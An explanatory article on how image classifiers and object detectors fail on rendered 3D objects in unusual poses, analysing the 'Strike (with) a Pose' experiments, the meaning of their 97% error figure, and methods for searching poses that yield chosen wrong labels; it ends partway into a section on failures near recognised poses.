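# Rendered unusual 3D poses that make image classifiers and object detectors fail

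## Object pose, rendering and image recognition

The pose of an object is its position and orientation relative to the camera. Image-recognition networks learn from photographs, which show most objects in only a few poses, with buses on their wheels and chairs on their legs. Researchers have therefore tested these networks on poses that photographs seldom show. They turn, tilt or move a 3D computer model of a familiar object, render an image of it, and check whether a trained network still names the object correctly. The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018), which put 30 objects, most of them vehicles, into random poses.

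The networks in this work are image classifiers, which give a name to a whole picture, and object detectors, which find the separate objects in a picture and name each one.

### Classifiers and ImageNet

A classifier takes in a grid of pixel colours and computes one raw score for every label on a fixed list. A function called softmax then turns the raw scores $z_1, \dots, z_n$ into positive numbers that sum to 1:

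$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With three labels and raw scores of 3, 1 and 0, the results are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. People usually call $p_i$ the network's confidence in label $i$, though it only measures how far that label outscores the others on the list. The list has no entry for "none of these", so a picture of something unlisted still gets confidences that add up to 1, and one of them has to be the largest.

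Most pose experiments use a list of 1,000 classes from ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million labelled photographs. A yearly competition used a subset of ImageNet that became the standard training set for classifiers. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the organisers entered each class name, along with synonyms and translations, into image search engines and paid crowd workers to confirm that each picture showed the right thing. From 2012 on, the training set held 1,281,167 photographs, with between 732 and 1,300 per class. The organisers encouraged workers to accept pictures regardless of occlusion, clutter or the number of objects, but pose was not on that list. The poses in the training set depend on what photographers uploaded, so a few poses may be over-represented, a problem called pose bias.

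Top-1 accuracy is the share of pictures for which the classifier's most confident label is correct. The competition used a more lenient rule, top-5, which accepts a match from any of five guesses, because a photograph labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple. A render of one object on a plain background doesn't have this ambiguity, and the pose experiments mostly report top-1 accuracy.

Top-1 scoring treats all errors alike. ImageNet has separate labels for minibus, minivan, moving van and police van (and for 120 breeds of dog), so a classifier that labels a minibus "minivan" scores zero, the same as one that labels it "safety pin". Russakovsky and colleagues tried a penalty that grew with the distance between two labels in a hierarchy of concepts, but dropped it because it ranked the competitors in the same order as the simpler measures. That is a good reason when the aim is to pick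 a winner, but a weaker one when the error rate itself is the finding.

### Detectors and MS COCO

A detector returns a list of rectangular boxes, each with a label and a score. Alcorn and colleagues used YOLOv3, a fast detector that Redmon and Farhadi introduced in *YOLOv3* (2018). For each candidate box, the network predicts four coordinates, an "objectness" score for whether the box contains anything, and a score for each class. The class scores are independent values between 0 and 1 rather than the output of a softmax, so one box can carry several labels, according to the review *YOLOv1 to YOLOv10* (2024).

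*Uncertainty Estimation in One-Stage Object Detection* (2019) reports 120,960 boxes in a detector's raw output for a single image of 1,024 by 1,920 pixels. A confidence threshold discards the boxes with low scores. Many of the remaining boxes still surround the same object, so non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the best box that remains. Alcorn and colleagues set the confidence threshold at 0.5 and the overlap limit at 0.4. Some later detectors skip non-maximum suppression; a table in *YOLO26* (2026) lists YOLOv10 (2024) and YOLO26 among them.

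Overlap here means intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Researchers also use it to check a detector's box against the true box, which a person has drawn, and the usual pass mark is 0.5. Russakovsky and colleagues give the example of a 10 by 10 pixel object inside a predicted box of 20 by 20 pixels. The shared area is 100 pixels and the combined area is 400, so the overlap is 0.25 and the box fails, even though it contains the whole object.

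Unlike a classifier, a detector can also err by returning nothing, which happens when no box clears the threshold. The percentage of poses a detector is reported to get wrong may therefore include missing boxes, wrong labels and badly placed boxes, or only some of these. Alcorn and colleagues did not score how well the boxes fit.

YOLOv3 was trained on MS COCO (Common Objects in Context). *Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire et al., 2014) describes 328,000 images with 2.5 million labelled objects in 91 categories, of which the version used for YOLOv3 has 80. The categories are everyday words such as "dog" and "bus", with no breeds or subtypes. A web search for "bike" mostly returns bikes in profile, alone and centred, which Lin and colleagues call the iconic view. To avoid this, they searched for pairs such as "dog + car", which returned more cluttered scenes. MS COCO should therefore contain more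 varied views than ImageNet, although the buses in its street scenes are still upright.

### From a 3D model to a picture

A renderer is a program that computes a picture from a description of a scene. Alcorn and colleagues described each scene with a mesh, textures, light, a camera and a background. The mesh gives the object's shape as a list of triangles, whose corners, called vertices, each have x, y and z coordinates. The 30 object models in their study averaged 9,908 triangles. A texture, such as the yellow paint of a school bus, is a flat image that the renderer wraps over the triangles.

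The program first positions the vertices according to the object's pose. It then projects each vertex onto the image by dividing its sideways and vertical offsets by its distance from the camera, so an object twice as far away appears half as wide. Next it works out which pixels each triangle covers and, where triangles overlap, keeps the nearest. A pixel's colour depends on the texture at that spot and on the light. Ambient light brightens all surfaces equally, while directional light brightens the surfaces that face it. The background fills the remaining pixels. Alcorn and colleagues mostly used a flat grey, the average colour of an ImageNet pixel. Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, used the same grey and two background photographs per object that matched its usual surroundings.

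Rendering makes it possible to change an object's pose while keeping the object, light and background fixed. In photographs, all of these tend to vary together. Compared with a photograph of an upright bus, one of an overturned bus probably shows a different vehicle, with dents, in different light, on a road full of emergency vehicles. If a classifier gets it wrong, we can't tell which difference caused the error. With a renderer, the correct label and exact pose are also known in advance, and producing a million more images takes only computing time. However, renders differ from photographs, and a network may make errors because of that difference.

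Earlier controlled image sets made with a real camera, such as COIL, NORB and ALOI, were mostly small or showed few objects of each kind. *What can we learn about CNNs from a large scale controlled object dataset?* (Borji, Izadi and Itti, 2015) first described the largest, iLab-20M, which has over 20 million pictures of toy vehicles on a turntable. The set covers 8 rotations, 11 cameras, 5 lighting conditions and 3 focus settings for each toy on each background.

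### The six numbers of a pose

Six numbers define an object's pose. Three are translations, which measure how far the object has moved sideways (x), up or down (y), and towards or away from the camera (z). The other three are rotation angles. Yaw turns the object about its vertical axis, as a car turns a corner. Pitch tips it forwards or backwards about the axis that runs from side to side. Roll turns it about the axis that runs from front to back, as when a plane dips a wing.

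Alcorn and colleagues combine the six in one formula, which the renderer applies to every vertex $v$ of the mesh:

$$v' = T + R_y R_p R_r\, v$$

Here $R_y$, $R_p$ and $R_r$ are the 3 × 3 matrices for yaw, pitch and roll, and $T$ is the vector of the three translations. The matrix nearest to $v$ acts first, so the object rolls, pitches, yaws and then moves by $T$.

Suppose that a bus sits with its centre at the origin and its front towards the camera. Let x point to the right of the picture, y up and z towards the camera. One vertex at the front edge of the roof is $v = (1, 2, 3)$: one unit to the right of the centre, two above it and three in front of it. Now pitch the bus by 90 degrees and leave yaw and roll at zero. By the usual convention pitch is a rotation about the x axis, and since the cosine of 90 degrees is 0 and the sine is 1,

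$$R_p v = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -3 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The vertex is still one unit to the right of the centre, but its three units in front have become three units below, and its two units above have become two units towards the camera. The bus now stands on its nose with its roof facing the camera. A translation of $T = (0, 0, -10)$ then moves the bus ten units away from the camera, which puts the vertex at $(1, -3, -8)$.

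The order of the rotations matters. Pitching the bus by 90 degrees and then yawing it by 90 leaves its nose pointing at the ground, because yaw only spins the bus about the vertical. Yawing first and then pitching, both about the fixed axes of the scene, leaves the nose pointing to the side. The same three angles can therefore describe different poses under different conventions, which makes it harder to compare angles across papers.

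Experimenters must also specify which poses to allow. Alcorn and colleagues let the angles take any value and let the depth run from −28 to 0, but kept the object's centre inside the camera's frame. Half of their camera's angle of view is 8.213 degrees, so at a distance $d$ the centre may lie at most $d \cdot \tan(8.213°)$ from the middle, or about 1.4 units at a distance of ten. The pose space consists of the set of allowed poses and the rule for drawing samples from it. The percentage of poses that a network gets wrong depends on both.

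### Pose, viewpoint and the plane of the image

Viewpoint is the place and direction from which the camera sees an object. On a plain background, moving the camera around a bus gives almost the same image as rotating the bus; only the shading differs, because the light stays fixed. In a real street, turning the camera upside down makes the whole scene appear upside down, while turning the bus upside down puts it on its roof in an upright street.

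Rotations also differ by axis. In-plane rotation turns the object within the picture, like the hand of a clock, so the same faces stay visible. Out-of-plane rotation turns the object in depth and brings other faces into view, so the new image can't be produced by rotating the old one. Abbas and Deny tested both, as well as a variant in which they rotated the whole rendered image, including the background.

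It is tempting to equate roll with in-plane rotation, but under the formula above that holds only while the bus faces the camera or faces directly away. For a bus seen from the side, roll tips the roof towards the camera or away from it, and pitch becomes the clock-hand rotation. (Even a sideways shift is not quite a flat movement: because of perspective, the camera sees a little more of one flank as the bus moves off centre.)

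### Canonical poses and unusual ones

The term "canonical view" comes from the psychology of perception, where Palmer, Rosch and Chase introduced it in 1981. *What object attributes determine canonical views?* (Blanz, Tarr and colleagues, 1996) describes the four original experiments, which used 15 familiar objects. In the first task, participants ranked 12 photographs of each object by how good a view it was. In the second, they heard an object's name and described their mental image of it, and in the third, they photographed the object from wherever they liked best. People favoured the same views in all three tasks. In the last experiment, they named objects faster the more canonical the view was.

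The preferred view was a three-quarter view, which shows several faces of an object at once. Computer-vision researchers use "canonical" more loosely, to mean the upright, frontal or side view in which people usually photograph an object. Experimenters choose how far a pose can differ from that view and still count as canonical. Abbas and Deny set the limit at 10 degrees from upright.

Psychologists have not settled why some views of an object are better than others. Blanz and colleagues list familiarity, the most obvious explanation, along with the object's geometry (some views hide its distinctive parts) and the way people handle it. They cite an experiment by Edelman and Bülthoff on invented shapes, in which participants had already seen all the test views but still recognised the shapes faster and with fewer errors from some of them. This difference shrank in a second session. People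 can therefore recognise an object better from some views without having seen those views more often, so exposure may not explain every effect of pose.

An unusual pose is rare or absent in the training photographs, such as a bus on its roof. A pose can be unusual without making the object hard to recognize. An overturned bus shows its wheels, windows and paint as clearly as an upright one, whereas a mobile phone seen exactly edge-on is a thin dark bar that anyone might fail to recognize.

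An unusual pose is also different from an unusual object, although researchers call both out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the data on which the network trained. If a classifier is given an image of an animal that is not among its 1,000 classes, no label is correct, and it would be sensible to reject the image. A school bus on its roof is still a school bus, which is one of the classes. Alcorn and colleagues hold that the network should give that label, and they count any other answer as an error.

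## The share of poses that a classifier gets wrong

Alcorn and colleagues measured how often a classifier errs by sampling poses at random, rendering them and counting the wrong labels. This shows how common the failures are, at least under the sampling rule used. The study also searched for poses that would produce a particular wrong label, but these searches show only that such poses exist.

The classifier was Inception-v3, a 2015 Google network with 77.45% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet photographs. The percentages below are for this network only.

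### Thirty objects that the network already recognised

Alcorn and colleagues bought about 100 3D models from online marketplaces and kept 30, one for each of 30 ImageNet classes that could appear in traffic. Nineteen of the models listed in their supplement are vehicles, from a motor scooter to a trailer truck, although the main text gives the number as 20. The rest include a traffic light, a parking meter, a street sign, a German shepherd, a bald eagle, a pair of jeans and an umbrella. They avoided the free public collections because most models there have poor textures.

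A 3D model stayed in the set only if its renders could pass for photographs and Inception-v3 recognised it with high confidence. Without the second condition, the network might mislabel a jeep on its roof simply because it never recognised that 3D model as a jeep in any pose. The second condition also guarantees a good score on ordinary poses, which makes that score partly a result of the selection.

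To measure it, they rendered 36 ordinary views of each object. The object stood upright in the middle of the picture at distances of 4, 6 and 8 units, and at each distance it was turned through a full circle in 12 steps of 30 degrees, so the views include its back and sides. Over all 1,080 renders, top-1 accuracy was 83.2%, top-5 accuracy was 96.9% and mean confidence was 0.78. Distance made little difference within this range. Top-1 accuracy was 84.2% at 4 units, 84.4% at 6 and 81.1% at 8.

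Strange angles may not explain the whole difference between this 83% and the accuracy on random poses, because the two tests also differ in other ways. The ordinary views had a white background instead of grey, and the object was always centred and fairly close. According to a caption in the supplement, the ordinary views also came from a different, slower renderer that the study otherwise used in its searches.

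### Ninety million random poses

For the main experiment, Alcorn and colleagues drew each of the six numbers uniformly from its allowed range. They rendered a million such poses per object in each of three lightings, for a total of 90 million pictures. They used a plain grey background because a classifier can sometimes guess the right label from the surroundings alone, and they wanted to test how it handles the object itself.

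Inception-v3 labelled 3.09% of the poses correctly for the median object. The well-known figure of 97% is the complement of this. The objects vary a great deal:

| Share of sampled poses labelled correctly | Objects |
|---|---|
| Under 1% | jeep (0.29%), moving van, beach wagon, minivan, minibus, pickup, tow truck, police van |
| 1% to 5% | parking meter, trailer truck, recreational vehicle, golf cart, sports car, cab, jeans, school bus (3.48%), ambulance, fire engine, garbage truck |
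| 5% to 15% | forklift, park bench, tiger cat, backpack, German shepherd, bald eagle, traffic light, cell phone |
| Over 15% | motor scooter (20.49%), street sign (26.32%), umbrella (49.88%) |

The 97% figure is the median error rate over the 30 objects, not the share of all pictures that the network got wrong. The mean accuracy over the objects is 7.1%, raised by the umbrella and a few others, so about 93% of the 90 million labels were wrong. Retellings tend to omit this distinction. *Neural Networks Easily Fooled by Common Objects Seen from New Angles*, a summary for the public by a co-author's employer, Adobe Research, reports errors in "97 percent of their poses overall". "Overall" is wrong for a median, but the difference between 93% and 97% hardly changes the message.

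With three million draws per object, chance error in each object's percentage is negligible (about a hundredth of a percentage point for the school bus). The choice of objects adds far more uncertainty. If the 30 were a random sample of street objects, which they are not, a 95% confidence interval for the median accuracy would run from about 1.3% to 5.7%. Each class also has only one 3D model, so one can't tell how much of the jeep's 0.29% is specific to that model.

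All eight objects with accuracy under 1% are road vehicles. Median accuracy was 2.05% for vehicles and 9.61% for the other objects. One possible reason is that ImageNet has many similar labels for vehicles but few that are close to "umbrella", for example. Alcorn and colleagues gave top-5 accuracy for the ordinary views but only top-1 for the random ones, so it is unknown how often the correct label for a random view was among the classifier's top five guesses but not first.

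Not all the errors are near misses. Inception-v3 labelled one render of the school bus "garbage truck", a similar vehicle, with a confidence of 0.99, but it labelled another "punching bag" with a confidence of 1.0. It labelled renders of the motor scooter "parachute" and "bobsled". Across all objects, the network produced 990 of its 1,000 labels, and 132 of them appeared for every object. A label needed to appear in only one picture in 90 million to be counted, so the counts for confident errors are more informative. With a confidence of at least 0.7, the network gave 797 different wrong labels, with a median of 240 per object.

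Most errors had low confidence, though. The median confidence was 0.21 for wrong labels and 0.41 for right ones (each figure is the median of the per-object medians). Both are far below the 0.78 for ordinary views, although that figure is a mean. For a typical object, discarding all answers with confidence below 0.5, for example, would remove most of the wrong labels but also more than half of the right ones.

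Alcorn and colleagues also plotted where in the pose space the errors lie. Because 97% of the draws were errors, the errors as a whole had to be spread about as evenly as the draws. The errors with a confidence of at least 0.7 were a smaller group that could have clustered, but they were also spread almost evenly over all six numbers that describe a pose. The correct answers clustered around a few rotation angles and at depths near the camera.

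### Bright, medium and dark

All three lighting settings used white ambient light and the same white lamp pointing straight down. The lamp's strength was 1.2 in the bright setting and 0.4 and 0.2 in the other two, while the ambient light's strength was 1.6, 1.0 and 0.5, respectively. For each object, Alcorn and colleagues calculated the largest difference in classifier accuracy between any two settings. The median of these differences was 2.29 percentage points.

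The paper correctly concludes that accuracy is low under every lighting condition it tested. The effect of lighting is larger in relative terms. If an object's accuracy rises from 2% to 4.3%, the gain is only 2.3 percentage points, but the network recognises more than twice as many of its poses. When accuracy is this close to zero, even a large relative change can be small in absolute terms.

For each object, they also listed the 50 most frequent labels under each of the three lighting conditions, then divided the number of labels on all three lists by the number on at least one. The median was 47.1%, or about 32 shared labels out of 68. Three random lists of 50 labels from 1,000 would rarely share even one, so the wrong labels depend considerably on the object and its pose, and many recur when the lighting changes.

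### Changing one number at a time

The random draws change all six numbers of a pose at once. To measure each number's effect separately, Alcorn and colleagues took 100 poses per object that the network had labelled correctly in the main experiment. For each pose, they redrew one number, such as the yaw angle, 100 times by the same sampling rule and kept the other five fixed. Repeating this for all six numbers gave 60,000 pictures per object. They also recorded the smallest change that produced an error for each starting pose.

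| Number redrawn | Median share of redraws labelled wrongly | Median smallest change that produced an error |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways position | 42% | 2.0 pixels |
| Vertical position | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
| Depth | 81% | 5.4% of the area of the object's bounding box |
| Yaw | 69% | 10.31° |
| Pitch | 83% | 8.02° |
| Roll | 81% | 9.17° |

If one of the three angles in a recognised pose is changed and the other five parameters stay the same, the classifier has a 17% to 31% chance of still recognising the object, compared with 3% for a completely new pose, so recognised poses lie in clusters. In the peer-reviewed version of their study, Alcorn and colleagues mapped such clusters for 15 vehicles. They kept the vehicles at the centre of the frame, at a depth of −3 and a yaw of 45 degrees, and varied only pitch and roll. The correct labels occupy small patches of the map.

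The position results are perhaps more surprising. Moving an object within the frame brings almost no new surface into view, yet the classifier still gets nearly half of the redraws wrong. Some of these errors may come from cropping, since the object's centre can land on the edge of the picture.

The 8.02 degrees in the last column is a median of minimum distances. For each starting pose, the researchers measured the distance to the nearest redraw that made the network fail. They took the median of these distances over an object's 100 starting poses, and then the median over the 30 objects. For many starting poses a smaller change was enough to make the network fail, and for as many it took a larger one, so 8 degrees is not a threshold below which the network always succeeds and above which it always fails.

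The figure also tells us something more reassuring than it seems to. When 100 angles fall at random on a circle, the nearest to the starting angle is typically about 1.2 degrees away, and four or five of them lie within 8 degrees. In the typical case, then, the network still gave the right label for those four or five, and a recognised pose had a margin of several degrees around it. Had the errors been scattered without regard to distance, a failure rate of 83% would have put the nearest one at about 1.5 degrees. (The decimals are no sign of precision. The table in the paper gives the angles as 0.18, 0.14 and 0.16 radians, and converting these rounded values to degrees yields 10.31, 8.02 and 9.17.)

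A new yaw angle spoils 69% of the labels here, yet the network got 83% right in the check on ordinary views, where the objects turned through a full circle of yaw. The starting poses probably explain the difference. They came from the random draws, so most of them may not have been upright. When an upright bus turns in yaw, the view only changes from the front to a side or the back. If the bus stands on its nose, the same turn can swap the roof for the underside. The network presumably also recognised some of the starting poses with only the low confidence typical of correct labels in the main experiment.

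### Balls

In a smaller test, Alcorn and colleagues ran the random sampling on five balls. The error rates were 4%, 4% and 5% for three soccer balls, 47% for a volleyball and 48% for a ping-pong ball. Many of the wrong labels for the last two were sensible, such as "golf ball" or "billiard ball" for the ping-pong ball.

They meant this as a test of shape, since a ball looks much the same from every side. They left open whether the classifier did so well on soccer balls because of their distinctive black-and-white pattern or because the training photographs show balls in all orientations.

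The test also serves as a control. The balls had the same random depths and positions as the trucks, but rotating them barely changed how they looked. If small size, cropping or the grey background were enough to make the network fail, it should have failed on soccer balls too, but it recognised at least 95% of them. This points to rotation as the main cause of the errors on the other objects, though it isn't conclusive. A soccer ball may remain recognisable at a size where a jeep and a pickup look alike, and the results for the volleyball and ping-pong ball show that a nearly constant appearance doesn't ensure the right label.

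### What "97% of pose space" means

The abstract of the study states that networks misclassify 97% of the pose space of familiar objects. It sounds like a property of the network and the object, as though one could measure the space of poses and find 97% of its volume coloured red. But a share of poses always depends on how one weights them. Let $e(w)$ be 1 if the network gets the pose $w$ wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and let $q(w)$ be the density with which the experimenter draws that pose. The measured error rate is then an estimate of

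$$E = \int e(w)\, q(w)\, dw$$

With the light and background held fixed, the network and the object determine $e$. The experimenter chooses $q$, and no choice is neutral, even for rotations alone.

#### Uniform angles and uniform orientations

Drawing yaw, pitch and roll uniformly favours poses in which the object stands on end. For the bus, the steepness of the nose depends only on pitch. Roll turns the bus about the line through its nose, so the nose stays where it is. Pitch raises or lowers the nose, and yaw then swings it around the vertical without changing its height.

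The bus is within 30 degrees of standing on its nose or tail when its pitch is between 60 and 120 degrees or between 240 and 300 degrees. These ranges cover 120 of the 360 degrees, so a third of the draws fall within them.

Suppose instead that the nose is equally likely to point in any direction, so that its tip is a random point on a sphere of radius 1. Archimedes showed that a horizontal slice of a sphere has a curved surface area proportional to its thickness, wherever the slice is. The height of the tip is therefore uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The nose is within 30 degrees of vertical when the height is above cos 30° = 0.866 or below −0.866, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.866, or about 13%. Uniform angles produce these steep poses two and a half times as often as uniform orientations do.

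Steep poses are probably among the hardest, so this inflates the error rate. It can't inflate it by much, however. To turn uniform angles into uniform orientations, one gives each draw with pitch $\theta$ the weight

$$\frac{\pi}{2}\,|\cos\theta|$$

The cosine appears because the circle that yaw traces on the sphere shrinks towards the poles, and the factor $\pi/2$ makes the weights average 1. No weight exceeds $\pi/2$, or about 1.57, so no object's accuracy can rise by more than that factor. The median accuracy would be at most 4.9%, and the median error rate at least 95%. Correcting for how the study drew its angles therefore makes little difference to the headline figure, although the geometric objection is valid.

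#### How few of the poses are upright

Both rules rarely produce the poses in which people normally see a bus. By the study's formula, the three rotations leave the tip of a line of length 1, pointing straight up through the roof, at a height equal to the cosine of the pitch times the cosine of the roll. The bus is within 30 degrees of upright if this product is at least 0.866. This happens in about 4.4% of draws under uniform angles and 6.7% under uniform orientations. Only about 0.5% of draws under uniform angles fall within the 10 degrees that Abbas and Deny allow for an upright pose.

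More than 95% of the sampled poses show the object tipped by more than 30 degrees. A network that recognised none of these and 83% of the rest would score 3.7%, close to the median that Alcorn and colleagues found. The 97% alone is therefore compatible with a network that recognises upright objects well and fails on nearly everything else.

For many of the vehicles, however, the per-object figures rule out this reading. The jeep's accuracy was 0.29%. Even if all of its correct labels were among the 4.4% of draws within 30 degrees of upright, the network would have recognised only 7% of those draws. For each of the eight vehicles below 1%, the same calculation gives at most 22%. The network must therefore have misclassified these vehicles in most of their roughly upright poses too, although Inception-v3 recognised upright views well when the object was centred and close. Moderate tilts and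 the object's size and position in the picture may each explain part of this.

#### Small and cropped objects

The sampling rule allows the object to be far away, or so close that it doesn't fit in the frame. Alcorn and colleagues noticed early on that depth had a large influence on the labels. How many pictures this affects depends on the scale of the objects and the position of the camera, and the paper gives neither for the main renderer. In the second renderer, the camera stood at z = 16 and the depth ran from −14 to 14, so the object was 2 to 30 units away. They set up that renderer to match the main one closely, so it's a fair guess that the main one used similar distances.

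The tangent of the camera's half-angle is 0.144, so an object that extends one unit from its centre in each direction fills the frame from top to bottom at a distance of 1/0.144, or 6.9 units. At 28 units it takes up a quarter of the height. At 2 units it would be about three and a half times as tall as the frame, so only part of it would show. If distances are drawn uniformly from 2 to 30 units, the object overfills the frame in about 18% of draws and takes up less than half the height in about 58%.

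Cropping is more common than this suggests, because the centre may lie anywhere in the frame. With the centre on the edge, half of the object is outside the picture, and with the centre in a corner, three quarters of it are. For the whole of a square outline of this size to be visible at a distance $d$, the centre must stay one unit away from every edge, which has a probability of

$$\left(1 - \frac{6.93}{d}\right)^2$$

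when $d$ is greater than 6.93, and of zero otherwise. This comes to about 26% at 14 units and 57% at 28. Averaged over all distances from 2 to 30, only 29% of the pictures would show the complete object. For an object half as large, the average is 52%. A picture that cuts off one bumper is hardly unfair to the classifier, but one that shows only a yellow panel is, and the pose space contains both.

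A person would also fail to recognise the object in some of these pictures, and each such picture adds to the 97% error rate without showing a weakness specific to the network. The results don't make clear how many errors are of this kind. The soccer balls suggest that the network can recognise some small or cropped objects. But for the main objects, the correctly labelled poses clustered near the camera, and changing only the depth made the network misclassify 81% of the poses it had recognised.

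#### Poses on a road

Alcorn and colleagues chose their objects with self-driving cars in mind, but the 97% would describe the error rate on roads only if $q$ were the distribution of poses that a car's camera captures. Nearly all vehicles on a road stand on their wheels, with any yaw and only a few degrees of pitch and roll. Their distances vary widely, and other traffic or the edge of the picture often hides part of them.

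The study does not report the error rate under such a distribution. The 17% error on ordinary views is too low an estimate, because those objects stood alone in the centre of the frame at close range. The 97% is also unsuitable, since more than nine tenths of it comes from poses tipped by over 30 degrees. The ceilings for the jeep and the other vans and trucks suggest that distance and position could push the figure well above 17%, but those ceilings depend on the study's own mixture of distances, plain backgrounds and cropped objects. The 90 million labels would allow a better estimate, since one could keep only the draws with little tilt and sort them by distance. The published results are not detailed enough for this, because they only break accuracy down by object and show how the correct labels are distributed over each pose parameter separately.

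An average over road poses would also hide the cases that worry the researchers most. If one vehicle in 10,000 lay on its side or roof and the network got every one of them wrong, the overall error rate would rise by at most a hundredth of a percentage point. Alcorn and colleagues argue that a self-driving car has to estimate at least some properties of such an object to react sensibly. The relevant measure would be the error rate for overturned vehicles alone, at distances where a car still has time to brake and with the whole vehicle in view. The random sampling included many such poses, but the study reports only one percentage per object, which combines them with all the others.

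## Searching for a pose that produces an error

To search for a pose that causes an error, a program renders an object, checks the classifier's answer and adjusts the pose until the answer is wrong. Random sampling instead estimates how often the classifier errs. Researchers call a pose found by such a search "adversarial", although Alcorn and colleagues also use the word for misclassified poses from random sampling.

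### Three separate claims

Discussions of this work tend to conflate three claims: that most sampled poses produce an error, that a failing pose lies close to a given pose the classifier gets right, and that a search can find a pose that produces a wrong label chosen in advance.

A turntable that moves in one-degree steps can show an object in 360 positions. If a classifier errs at every multiple of 10 degrees and nowhere else, it gets 90% of the positions right, yet every position is within 5 degrees of a failure. When a pose has more numbers to vary, failures can be much rarer and still be close to every pose. If each of a pose's six numbers moves in whole steps and the classifier errs exactly when all six are multiples of ten, only one pose in a million fails, but every pose has a failure within five steps in each number.

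Suppose the classifier mislabels the object at 300 consecutive positions of the turntable and labels it correctly at the other 60. Its error rate is 83%, but from the middle of the correct range the object has to turn about 30 degrees before the label changes. If the classifier outputs "snowplow" at every failing position, no search of these positions will find one labeled "harmonica", however high the error rate.

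Sampling measures average-case failure, the integral $E$ of the previous section. Searching tests for worst-case failure, which for a single object means whether any pose in the allowed range fails. Studies therefore report a success rate, usually the share of objects or starting pictures for which the search found a failure. A success rate of 98% may mean that the search found a failing pose for 98% of objects, not that 98% of poses fail. Widening the range of allowed poses cannot improve the worst case, but it may raise or lower the error rate.

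### Aiming for a chosen label

Alcorn and colleagues looked for the pose that gives the highest confidence in a chosen wrong label $t$, while keeping the mesh, textures, light, background and camera fixed:

$$w^* = \arg\max_{w} f_t(R(w))$$

Here $w$ is again the pose, $R(w)$ the rendered picture and $f_t$ the classifier's confidence in $t$. In practice they minimised the cross-entropy loss, $\mathcal{L} = -\log f_t$, which gives the same best pose as maximising $f_t$. The loss is about 4.6 when the confidence is 0.01, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and zero when it is 1.

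The usual way to minimise a loss is gradient descent, which calculates how the loss changes with each number and moves each number a little in the direction that lowers it. This is routine for a classifier alone, but an ordinary renderer makes it difficult because it colours each pixel according to the nearest triangle. As the edge of a triangle moves across the picture, a pixel's colour stays the same and then jumps, so there is no useful slope to follow. Alcorn and colleagues compared three ways around this.

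The simplest method, depth-constrained random search, uses no gradients. Because depth strongly affects the predicted labels, the search first draws 10 random poses at each of 30 evenly spaced depths. It then draws more random poses between the two depths that gave the highest confidence in the target class.

Another estimates the slope by finite differences. It nudges one number up and down by a tiny amount, renders both pictures and compares the losses:

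$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i} \approx \frac{\mathcal{L}(w_i + h/2) - \mathcal{L}(w_i - h/2)}{h}$$

The step $h$ was 0.001, and each update subtracted 0.001 times the slope from the number being adjusted. The method stores each angle as its cosine and sine because 359 degrees and 1 degree are far apart as numbers but almost the same rotation. This gives nine numbers to adjust, three for position and two for each of the three angles.

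The remaining method uses a differentiable renderer by Kato and colleagues, which replaces the jump in a pixel's colour with a gradual blend. This allows gradients to be computed from the classifier's output back to the pose, but they are approximate, and Alcorn and colleagues found them surprisingly noisy. Building the object's rotation out of 50 successive rotations helped, but using six cameras at once instead of one lowered the success rate from 44% to 23% in a test with the bald eagle.

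For each of the 30 objects, the targets were the 50 wrong labels that random sampling had produced most often. Each method was run 50 times per target. All runs started from the best of 300 poses drawn by the depth-constrained procedure and lasted 100 iterations.

| Method | Median share of runs that hit the target | Median confidence in the target |
|---|---|---|
| Depth-constrained random search | 78% | 0.29 |
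| Finite differences | 92% | 0.41 |
| Differentiable renderer | 32% | 0.22 |

The 32% is not strictly comparable with the other two figures, because the differentiable renderer produces different pictures. Alcorn and colleagues had to tune its lighting by hand and subdivide the meshes into about 15 times as many triangles, and some differences remained. The choice of targets probably put it at a further disadvantage, since a label that is common in one renderer's pictures may be rarer in the other's. They still believe that finite differences give better slopes. Their preliminary tests within the differentiable renderer supported this, but they published no figures from them.

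The comparison between 78% and 92% is also uneven, because random search takes one picture per iteration, whereas finite differences need 18, two for each of nine numbers. Over 100 iterations, that makes 100 pictures against 1,800. Alcorn and colleagues did not report how random search does with 1,800 pictures, and it might well close the gap.

#### Why guessing works so well

If a label covers a share $p$ of the pose space, the chance that $n$ independent random poses include it at least once is

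$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With 400 draws and a label that covers 0.4% of the poses, the formula gives 80%, close to the 78% in the experiment. The match is loose because the procedure doesn't draw its depths uniformly. For a given number of draws, the result depends on the share of poses that give the target label, not on the number of parameters. With six parameters and a suitable label, that share can be large enough for guessing to find such a pose.

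A search that alters the pixels instead of the pose cannot rely on independent random guesses. A colour picture of 299 by 299 pixels, the size Inception-v3 takes, consists of 268,203 numbers, and practically none of the small random changes to them produce a chosen label. The search therefore has to follow gradients or build on its earlier attempts.

Slopes are also less useful than usual in pose space. Alcorn and colleagues' maps show small, scattered patches of correct labels, so gradient descent tends to end up in the dip nearest its starting point. The updates were also small: a constant slope of 1 changes a pose parameter by 0.1 over a whole run, or about six degrees for a rotation. Unless the slopes were much steeper, the 300 random pictures at the start may also account for a good part of the 92%.

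The targets for each object were its 50 most common wrong labels. These were deliberately easy, because an object with a fixed shape and texture can only be made to resemble certain things. The hit rates therefore don't show that a search could reach an arbitrary label.

### Failures close to a recognised pose

The 8 degrees in the previous section came from redrawing one number at random. If only a few numbers vary, testing every pose on a grid shows directly where failures lie relative to successes. Hamdi and Ghanem (2019) did this in *Towards Analyzing Semantic Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, varying the camera's angle around the object and its angle above the horizontal. They rendered 100 shapes from ten classes at intervals of 3 degrees, about 4,000 pictures per shape, and recorded four networks' confidence in the correct label.

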